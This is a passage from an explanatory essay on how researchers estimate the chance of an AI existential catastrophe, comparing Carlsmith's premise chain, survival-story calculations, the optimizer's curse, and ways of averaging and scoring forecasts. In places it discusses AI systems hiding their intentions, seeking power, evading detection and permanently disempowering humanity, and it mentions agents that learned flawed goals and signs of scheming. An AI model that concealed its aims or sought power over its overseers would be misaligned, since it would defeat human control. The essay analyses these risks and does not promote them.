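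One cause is that people forget to assume the earlier steps. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems will be good at hiding their intentions. If they are, the chance of great damage is 90%, and the chance that people then lose control permanently is also 90%. If they aren't, both chances are 10%. Someone who considers each event separately will give it 50% and multiply to get 25%. The correct figure is:

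0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

If great damage has occurred, the systems are probably good at hiding their intentions, so the chance of losing control rises from 50% to 82%.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who is 98% sure of each of six steps should give the whole chain a probability of 89%. If they write 90% for each step instead, they get 53%.

A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. He put the chance of catastrophe above 77%.

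Carlsmith defended splitting a claim into premises because leaving it whole can hide how much it requires. Forecasters often split questions about war because people jump from a border clash to an invasion without considering the steps between. Carlsmith also restated his argument with fewer premises, and in a version about avoiding catastrophe instead of causing it. He thought power-seeking scenarios outside his six premises would add only a percentage point or two.

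The superforecasters' gap may not be a fallacy either, because the product of a group's median estimates can differ from its median total even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives totals of 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

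As a check, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the total they would have given directly, and in which direction. Someone whose steps multiply to 0.2% but who believes the chance is 1% has made a mistake. One of the steps may be wrong, the steps may leave out a route to catastrophe, or the overall impression may be wrong. Until they find the mistake, they can't claim that the multiplication supports either figure.

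### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask what would save humanity. They describe four ways to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

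Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of this is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it for several imaginary people, four of whom appear here.

| Chance that this saves humanity if the ones above have failed | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
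| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Harmless goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Detecting and disabling | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper describes this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, but that differs only by a factor of three, since one person gives it 99.99% and the other 34%.)

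Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's answers because each way of surviving faces a serious difficulty. Money and talent are pouring into AI, a ban would require rivals to cooperate for a very long time, powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and no method of detection is perfectly reliable. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%".

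Their argument is a better case for taking the danger seriously than for that minimum. They point out that someone who gives scientific barriers or a ban an 80% chance of saving humanity must give the other two a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the total risk under 5%. But 75% is not an extreme figure. Someone who thinks 95% is reasonable gets a risk of 1%, and the four difficulties don't show that 95% is too high.

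One in a million is much harder to reach, because each of the four would need about a 97% chance of working. Detection, for instance, would have to succeed 97% of the time in a world where science has found no barrier, governments have failed to agree on a ban, and powerful systems already have destructive goals. Those failures make it more likely that the world is badly organised or that the problem is harder than people thought, so detection should be less reliable there than it seems today.

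This method also multiplies probabilities, so it can go wrong in the same ways as Carlsmith's. Someone who forgets to assume that the earlier ways of surviving have failed will again get a total that is too low. But reluctance to use extreme numbers tends to raise the total here, because a person who is 99% sure that a safeguard will work may write 90%. Leaving out a way of surviving also raises the total. For example, people might survive because disempowering everyone on Earth proves too difficult, even for systems that people can't stop. Giving this fifth way a 50% chance would halve every figure in the bottom row.

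### One person, two answers

A consistent person should get the same total from both methods if both concern the same outcome and deadline. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's control over their own lives as destruction, but not a world in which AI systems merely hold political power.

Suppose someone answers both sets of questions about the same outcome by 2070. They first accept Carlsmith's six probabilities. Later, thinking about survival, they give scientific barriers a 35% chance of saving humanity, a ban 10%, harmless goals 50%, and detection 40%. The table shows both sets of answers as chances that something goes wrong. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises share a row, with a combined probability of 26% (65% × 40%).

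| What has to happen | From the six premises | From the ways to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI becomes possible | 65% | 65% |
| People build it | 80% | 90% |
| Its goals are dangerous | 40% | 50% |
| People fail to stop it | 26% | 60% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Total | 5.1% | 17.6% |

The same person has given the same event probabilities of 5% and 18%. Most of the difference comes from the fourth row. Whether they imagined a takeover or a defence, it seemed to require a lot of success from the winning side. They had not considered cases where people fail to disable the dangerous systems but the systems don't manage to take over either, perhaps because they obstruct each other.

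The person should ask how often a takeover would follow if detection failed, rather than average 5% and 18%, which would leave the mistake in place. If they say half the time, the 60% becomes 30%, close to the 26% from the premises, and the total on the right falls to 8.8%. They can then compare their reasons for 80% and 90% in the second row, and for 40% and 50% in the third. If they settle on 85% and 45%, keep the 30%, and accept 95% in the last row, both methods give 7%. Someone else might decide that the 26% was too low and end with a higher estimate.

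### Choosing a method

Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods researchers had used to estimate the likelihood of existential catastrophes. They rated each method on how well it used the evidence (rigour), how well it handled uncertainty, how easily a small team could apply it (accessibility), and how useful its results were.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
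| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
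| Structured group estimates | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are the reviewers' informal judgements. The best-known analytical argument, the doomsday argument, uses our place in human history to estimate how much of it remains. One version puts the chance of extinction over the next 5,100 years at less than 2.5%, and another puts it at 20% over the next century. Neither version uses information about AI, so the argument can't be used to tell a dangerous technology from a harmless one.

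The highest-rated method is to adapt a large scientific model, as researchers have done with climate models and simulations of flu pandemics, but no comparable model exists for AI systems taking power. Prediction markets, in which people trade on an outcome, have the same flaw as any bet on extinction, because no one would be left to collect the winnings. Another method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but their accuracy, like that of superforecasters, may not carry over to events that have never happened.

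Davidson's formula is a simple model with extrapolation. Carlsmith's product and the survival calculation are also simple models in form, but every number in them is an opinion. All the earlier sources on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed also relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

A fault tree extends both calculations. Engineers use these diagrams to trace a breakdown back to its causes, with "and" where several things must fail together and "or" where any one failure is enough. A tree for AI could have one branch for systems that seek power and another for terrorists who use AI. If the branches had chances of 5% and 3% and were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%. Joining the branches with "or" addresses the complaint that a single chain leaves out other routes to disaster. A Bayesian network also records how each event changes the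 chances of the others. In the earlier example, it would include the systems' skill at hiding their intentions and give the correct 41% instead of 25%.

Neither diagram improves the numbers people put into it, so those numbers should come from a group following a structured process. In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts argue directly and doesn't press them to agree. Beard and colleagues recommended this kind of approach for AI in particular, where loosely organised surveys were the norm.

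Such a group should give a range for each step, but it shouldn't just multiply all the low ends and then all the high ends. If four steps each range from 30% to 70%, multiplying this way gives a total between 0.8% and 24%. The true range is narrower unless the four errors tend to go together, because all four steps are unlikely to lie at the same extreme. The group can use a Bayesian network to calculate how likely each total is, including the effect of errors that go together.

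Having a structured group work through a fault tree or a Bayesian network is the most likely of these methods to produce a defensible range for the chance of an AI catastrophe. The group can use Davidson's formula to get a starting figure for the arrival of the technology, and check its total by working through the ways to survive. One person can do a rough version, as Carlsmith did, but the range will reflect only that person's uncertainty.

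A group also makes it harder to dismiss a disaster without giving a reason. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, many disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. After that they gave estimates that broadly agreed. One expert still called it impossible, but now explained that public health measures would always be enough to stop such a pandemic.

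## Checking whether an estimate is too high

An estimate can be thousands of times too high even when the arithmetic behind it is correct. People may give a scenario a probability of a few per cent only because someone has described it to them. They may also worry about AI more than other risks because AI is the danger they happened to overestimate.

### The detective and the million suspects

Yudkowsky and Nesov's *Privileging The Hypothesis* describes an imaginary murder in a town of a million people, with no witnesses and hardly any clues. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, because he could have done it. Everyone else in town could have done it too, so the chance that Snodgrass is the killer is about one in a million. He is either guilty or innocent, but that doesn't make each option 50% likely. The detective's mistake is called privileging the hypothesis, which means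 singling out a possibility without enough evidence to justify the attention.

A sceptic can say the same about many stories of AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives an example of the speculation behind the XPT's forecasts, in which an AI system cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipes out humanity by accident. No evidence points to this outcome over the countless other things a powerful system could do, most of which would leave the temperature alone. Someone who has just read the story may still feel that it deserves at least 1%.

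But even if Snodgrass is innocent, someone else may have committed the murder. Likewise, a sceptic who shows that one scenario has a one-in-a-million chance has shown little about the total chance of catastrophe. If there are 10,000 such scenarios and no two can happen together, their combined chance is 1%. The total includes every future that ends in catastrophe, even those nobody has described.

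### A narrow target or a broad one

Some people argue that catastrophe is unlikely because it requires so much. An AI system would have to have a goal that conflicts with human survival or freedom, and pursue it at the expense of everything else it learned to value. It would then have to defeat governments and other AI systems, and stay in control permanently. Killing everyone would also be hard, since a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the usual argument for AI risk, but says that further work may fill them.

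The argument that catastrophe is a broad target starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. A system whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess could both use more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. On this view, a system would have reason to seek power whatever its exact goal, and a good future is the narrow target because it requires a system that has the right goals. Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* accepts that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low".

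The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the argument for a broad target. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would be likely to seek power.
3. They would be likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

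The other two claims don't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals might likewise refuse to sacrifice some of them for power.

A flawed goal isn't necessarily dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no reason to take over the world. Researchers have accidentally taught systems worse goals. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence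 whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

That refusal is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer without acting on it. Thorstad notes that a system that aimed to disempower people would not reveal its plans. His paper shows that the third claim needs a much better argument than anyone has given for it. But a claim without a good argument can still be true, so the paper does not justify a tiny probability.

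Neither side can work out how likely an AI is to have safe goals by counting the possible goals. Most conceivable goals may leave out human welfare, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people like. Researchers have to learn what goals this training produces, including in systems capable of deceiving their testers.

### The optimizer's curse

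Even someone with no bias towards alarm will tend to overestimate whichever risk comes out on top of a list. Suppose ten dangers each have a true chance of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct, or ten times too high. The chance that at least one danger gets an estimate of 1% is:

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ = 98%

A researcher who ranks the ten risks will almost always find that the highest estimate is 1%, although that risk is no more dangerous than the others. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

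In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) shows how ranking existential risks by estimated probability can put an overestimated risk first. In a small example, threat A has a true chance of 0.25% and threat B has a true chance of 1%. Evaluators put A at 2%, which is eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, which is nearly right, so A wrongly ranks first. If they had underestimated A by the same factor, it would have stayed in second place and attracted little attention.

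The full model is a computer simulation with four steps:

1. A researcher considers 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, in which threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The minimum is one in ten million.
2. The researcher estimates each threat with a random error. About two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.
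3. The researcher ranks the threats by estimated probability.
4. The program compares the top estimate with that threat's true probability, then repeats the whole process thousands of times.

The median overestimate in the model was a factor of 60,000. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, when its true chance was 0.00002%. The model's error sizes were based on the spread of answers in expert surveys, but its power law was more of a guess. Power laws roughly describe earthquakes, war deaths and terrorist attacks, but each of those laws covers one kind of event, whereas the model compares different kinds of danger.

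| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Standard | 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about a million times |
| Smaller errors and a wider spread of true risks | more than 100 times |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | at least 10 times |

Some combinations of settings remove the overestimate altogether, and others raise it to a factor of a trillion.

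The curse also inflates estimates for speculative dangers more than for well-studied ones. In another simulation, titotal made estimates typically wrong by a factor of ten for well-studied threats, which were half of the total, and by a factor of 100 for speculative ones. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord rated the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. Someone who agreed with both estimates, but thought the one for AI was much less certain, could therefore consider nuclear war the greater threat.

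### How much the model assumes

A commenter on the post, dan.pandori, objected that the true risks spanned only about two orders of magnitude while the errors spanned eight, so the errors were bound to dominate. In reply, titotal ran the version with smaller errors and more varied risks, and still got an overestimate of more than a hundredfold.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model allows for almost no threats that really are likely. The power law does give only one threat in 100,000 a true chance of 1% or more, so a list of 100 threats has only a one in 1,000 chance of containing any. Under these assumptions, a researcher who estimates a risk at 1% should correct it to about one in three million.

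Suppose someone instead starts out thinking the chance of an AI catastrophe is anywhere between one in ten million and certainty, with each factor of ten equally likely. With errors of the same size, an estimate of 1% should then come down only to about 0.4%. This starting point would be absurd for all 100 threats, since it would give nearly 30 of them a chance above 1%, but it may be reasonable for AI alone. The size of the correction depends on whether AI resembles a threat picked at random, which we can't learn from the simulation. Jim Buhler raised a similar difficulty in the comments. Researchers know roughly how well a typical health charity works, so they can distrust a result far above the average, but they have no such average for existential risks.

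People who never ranked any threats may think the curse doesn't affect them. titotal answers that these people are estimating the risk from AI rather than from supervolcanoes because others had already ranked AI highly, and that a closely connected community then spread the early errors. Jack_S replies that people from quite different backgrounds, such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became worried because of the arguments themselves, and points to newer evidence, including AI's hacking abilities and signs of scheming. The curse doesn't affect evidence that people gather after choosing a risk to study, provided they don't select the evidence for being alarming.

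The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate that rests mainly on intuition and came first in a ranking. It doesn't justify dividing the estimate by 50,000, and titotal warns that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

### Thorstad's 0.00002%

One philosopher, Thorstad, reached a figure as low as the model's without using the curse. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) published other people's probabilities for the six premises of his report. Open Philanthropy had asked them for rough subjective probabilities in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Thorstad's probabilities multiply to about one in 4.5 million by 2070.

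| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Carlsmith's figure divided by Thorstad's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 0.9 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 2 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
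| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1 |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.00002% | about 230,000 |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from two premises, about the difficulty of building safe systems and about permanent disempowerment, which together account for a factor of 32,000. In his review, Thorstad asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. He later told Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, that he didn't think existential risk was very high. He admired effective altruism's work on global health for its evidence, but thought the movement's most speculative claims about the future lacked such evidence.

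Some readers found Thorstad's total laughable, and the lowest total from the other named reviewers was 0.4%. Multiplying several moderately small probabilities can produce a tiny total, so a tiny total is not absurd in itself. His critics have a better case against two of the probabilities he multiplied, 0.1% and 0.5%, which allow very little for the chance that his reasoning is wrong.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Thorstad's reasoning about safe systems is mistaken, and that Carlsmith's 40% is right if it is. The probability of that premise becomes:

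0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 2.1%

The same allowance raises the probability of permanent disempowerment from 0.5% to 2.5%. This brings the total to about one in 44,000, a hundred times Thorstad's original total. If one mistake would make both answers too low, such as underrating how strongly AI systems will seek power, the total is about one in 2,800. Even a one in 32,000 chance of such a mistake would double Thorstad's original total.

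Thorstad could reject Carlsmith's 40% as a fallback. If he used the superforecasters' answers to the same two premises instead, 58% and 5%, a 5% chance of a shared mistake would give an estimate of one in 16,000. Thorstad's 0.00002% is therefore very hard to defend as an overall estimate, but his doubts could still support a figure more than a hundred times lower than Carlsmith's 5%.

### A low figure or no figure?

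The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or their own track record, and that none of these is available for an AI catastrophe.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past cases, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

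A theory can help people estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

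A good forecasting record is not always enough to make a claim believable. Few people would believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if that person had correctly called many elections. It is also very hard to tell from an ordinary record whether someone exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show which is better under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Such a test is feasible, but forecasters who did well on it might still misjudge the risk from AI.

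Estimates may also be inflated for two reasons. People in the AI safety community can give a high number to show commitment. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they answer 0% for an event that then happens, so they have a reason to aim high when unsure.

If the argument is right that a probability needs a reference class, a theory or a record to support it, then one in a million is as unfounded as 10%, because both lack all three. The reasons estimates get inflated suggest that published figures are too high, but not by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, since they write that even the superforecasters' estimates may be vast overestimates and that nobody can know for sure.

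They do lean towards low estimates in places. They find the reasons to think estimates are too low less persuasive and don't discuss them, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. That principle is about who must justify a policy, so it can't show how likely a catastrophe is. They also remark that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which suggests they would reserve the term for figures around 0.015%.

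Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it. Applied consistently, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports giving no precise figure rather than a low one.

### Failed prophecies and failed denials

Sceptics can also point to a long record of failed predictions of doom. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. According to titotal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the most prominent people warning about AI, named "nanowar" as the top threat in 1999 and expected it by 2015. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster,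 especially from people who have made several.

Failed predictions of human extinction can't justify an estimate as low as one in a million. If 1,000 such predictions had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a chance of about one in 1,000. The record also could only contain failures, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction.

Some warnings about smaller disasters come true, and people survive to see it. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists were among the few groups warning of a pandemic before Covid. Other warnings lead people to prevent the disaster. In 1974 chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase out those gases.

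The failed denials of balloons and aircraft concern a different part of the estimate, whether human-level AI will arrive at all, and they are a reason not to be sure that it won't. The failed prophecies count against being sure that its arrival will end in disaster. A person who accepts both points could give arrival a 90% chance and catastrophe after arrival a 1% chance, for an overall estimate of 0.9%. Neither record can show whether that 1% should be 10% or 0.01%. Both consist largely of mistakes that people remember because they were embarrassing, and none of the cases involved a technology that could outthink its users.

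## Combining and scoring answers that differ by orders of magnitude

The XPT's participants disagreed about AI far more than their groups' medians suggest. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, studied 163 individual estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. He expressed them as yearly risks, which can be converted back to risks over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

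| Answers above zero | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.000000000013% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | about 1 in a million |
| Median | 0.013% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.59% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.2% | 92% |

The 5th percentile is roughly one in a million, so about eight people gave that answer or a lower one. Another seven answered exactly zero. About one participant in eleven therefore put the risk at one in a million or lower, and about one in twenty put it above 37%.

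These figures fit the tournament's other results. The overall median of 1% lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, so mixing the two groups does not explain the spread. The AI experts agreed more with one another, but even without two very low answers, theirs ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The groups also differed on the nearer deadline of 2030, for which the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was one in a million and the AI experts' was 0.02%, 200 times as high.

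Some forecasters may have been picturing different events. The XPT defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which requires the loss of 99.99994% of humanity. In a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Grilo guessed that many forecasters had in mind losses of 99% to 99.99%, which are probably much more likely than extinction as the XPT defined it.

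### Four averages of one panel

Suppose ten people give these probabilities for an AI catastrophe: 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. We calculate the mean, median and geometric mean as before. For the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean, and convert the result back to a probability. Here the geometric mean of the odds is 0.00353 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.00353/1.00353, or 0.35%.

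The table also shows what happens if the last person changes 0.0001% to zero.

| Average | Original answers | With the zero | Zero left out | Zero counted as 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.8% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| Median | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0.32% | 0% | 0.77% | 0.16% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.35% | 0% | 0.87% | 0.18% |

The single zero makes both geometric means zero. Analysts often avoid this by leaving zeros out, but then the geometric mean perversely rises from 0.32% to 0.77% when the panel's most sceptical member lowers their estimate to zero.

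Grilo left out the XPT's seven zeros as unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive. He supposed that these people meant an astronomically low risk. Without them, the geometric mean for AI extinction by 2100 is about 0.43%. If we count each zero as one in a million, it falls to 0.30%. If we count each as one in 100 billion, the lowest answer anyone else gave, it falls to 0.18%. Seven people out of 163 can therefore more than halve the result, and nobody knows what number they would have written instead of zero, so organisers should ask them. If it is too late to ask, organisers can publish the number of zeros and show the average with two or three different values in their place.

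### When each average is justified

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the ten panellists has the correct probability but has no idea which. Each then has a 10% chance of being right, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 8.8%. More than half of that comes from the person who answered 50%, so it matters a great deal whether that person meant an even chance or "I don't know".

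The median is better for describing what a typical respondent believes. Zeros, typing errors and a few extreme answers barely change it. But it leaves out a lot of information. For example, it would still be 1.5% if the four most worried people all changed their answers to 99%.

The ordinary geometric mean of probabilities can give chances of catastrophe and survival that don't add up to 100%. The same panel's estimates for survival are 50%, 80%, 90% and so on, and their geometric mean is 89.5%. Adding the 0.32% for catastrophe gives 89.9%, about 10 percentage points too low. With the geometric mean of odds, the two results always add up to 100%. When every answer is very small, the two means are almost the same.

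Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes sense when everyone is estimating the same quantity and their errors multiply the odds by some factor that is as likely to raise them as to lower them, because the errors then tend to cancel. The geometric mean also changes sensibly with new evidence. Suppose two people give 50% and 1%, and a discovery then multiplies each person's odds by ten. The geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold. The ordinary mean of the probabilities rises from 25.5% to about 50%, so the odds based on it rise only about threefold.

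However, errors about tiny probabilities may not be balanced. Stan Pinsent, another commenter on Morris's post, thought people were much more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than to make the opposite mistake. That would make the geometric mean of odds too high, though it would be too low if the smallest answers mostly came from overconfident people. A single answer of 100% would also take the whole panel's estimate to 100%, just as a single answer of 0% would take it to 0%.

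### Averaging opinions and averaging possible worlds

The headline result of Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* depends on the choice of average. Bates asked people for the probability of each step in a chain leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, then simulated many forecasts by drawing an answer for each step and multiplying them. The geometric mean of the odds in these forecasts corresponds to a risk of 1.6%. The ordinary mean is 9.65%, six times as high.

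Bates also interpreted the spread of these forecasts as a spread of possible worlds. On this reading, there is a 33.2% chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that we live in one where it is above 35%. Critics objected that a probability averaged over possible worlds has to be the ordinary mean. That follows from the rules of probability:

P(catastrophe) = the sum over all worlds of P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

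In Bates's own figures, worlds with a risk above 35% have a total probability of 7.6%. They contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6% even if every other world is perfectly safe.

To see why, suppose a player has a 10% chance of drawing a black ball from an urn. The organiser can arrange this in several ways by first choosing one of two urns at random.

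| Arrangement | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of an urn with 9.9% black balls or one with 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of an urn with 1% or one with 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 90% chance of an urn with 0.1%, 10% chance of one with 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The player draws a black ball one time in ten under every arrangement. Someone who priced a bet using the geometric mean of odds would lose money under the last two arrangements.

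Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable default for combining forecasts, and that the argument about averages distracted from the essay's main point, that it is important to look at the whole range. The reply has some force, because the artificial forecasts came from people's opinions. When two people disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, one of them may have misjudged the evidence, and taking the geometric mean of their odds can reduce such errors. But if Bates defends the 1.6% by treating the forecasts as opinions, then the 33.2% is only a share of artificial forecasts. Bates can't also read it as a one in three chance that we live in a safe world, because that would require treating each forecast as a possible world.

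One of the critics proposed using both averages in turn. The analyst first combines people's opinions about each step with a geometric average, keeps a range around the result to represent the remaining uncertainty, and then takes the ordinary mean over that range. If the combined estimate is 1% but 0.1%, 1% and 10% all seem equally likely to be correct, the probability to use for a bet is:

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%

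Uncertainty about the order of magnitude thus raises the figure. For the panel of ten, this procedure would give more than 0.35%. How much more depends on how much uncertainty remains after hearing everyone's views, which is a judgement that no averaging formula can replace.

### What a score can measure if the catastrophe never happens

Giving more weight to forecasters with good records would be better than weighting everyone equally, if those records showed who was good at estimating very small probabilities. Two scores are commonly used to judge forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

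| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if nothing happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If there is no catastrophe, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get Brier scores only 0.0001 apart (0.0002 for researchers who double the score) and logarithmic penalties only 0.01 apart. If there is a catastrophe, the Brier scores are still only 0.02 apart but the logarithmic penalties are 9.2 apart, although after human extinction nobody would be left to calculate them.

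Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended logarithmic scoring for such questions. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who wrongly declares something impossible, and good forecasts on later questions can't make up for that, as they can for the worst Brier score. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some scholars would prefer a score that penalizes underestimating an existential risk more than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues rejected this because it would encourage forecasters to exaggerate and damage trust in them. They argued that policymakers should allow for the difference in stakes after receiving an honest forecast.

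Superforecasters mostly earned their records on questions where neither score faces this difficulty. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers of the American intelligence tournaments in which superforecasters emerged chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The organisers avoided questions so easy that almost everyone would get them right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. The paper answered Nassim Taleb and others, who had called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that claimed to assess extreme risks by running tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the programme had never aimed to estimate such risks, but conceded that nobody had tested whether its methods could help with them, and that there were good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink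 towards zero as events become rarer.

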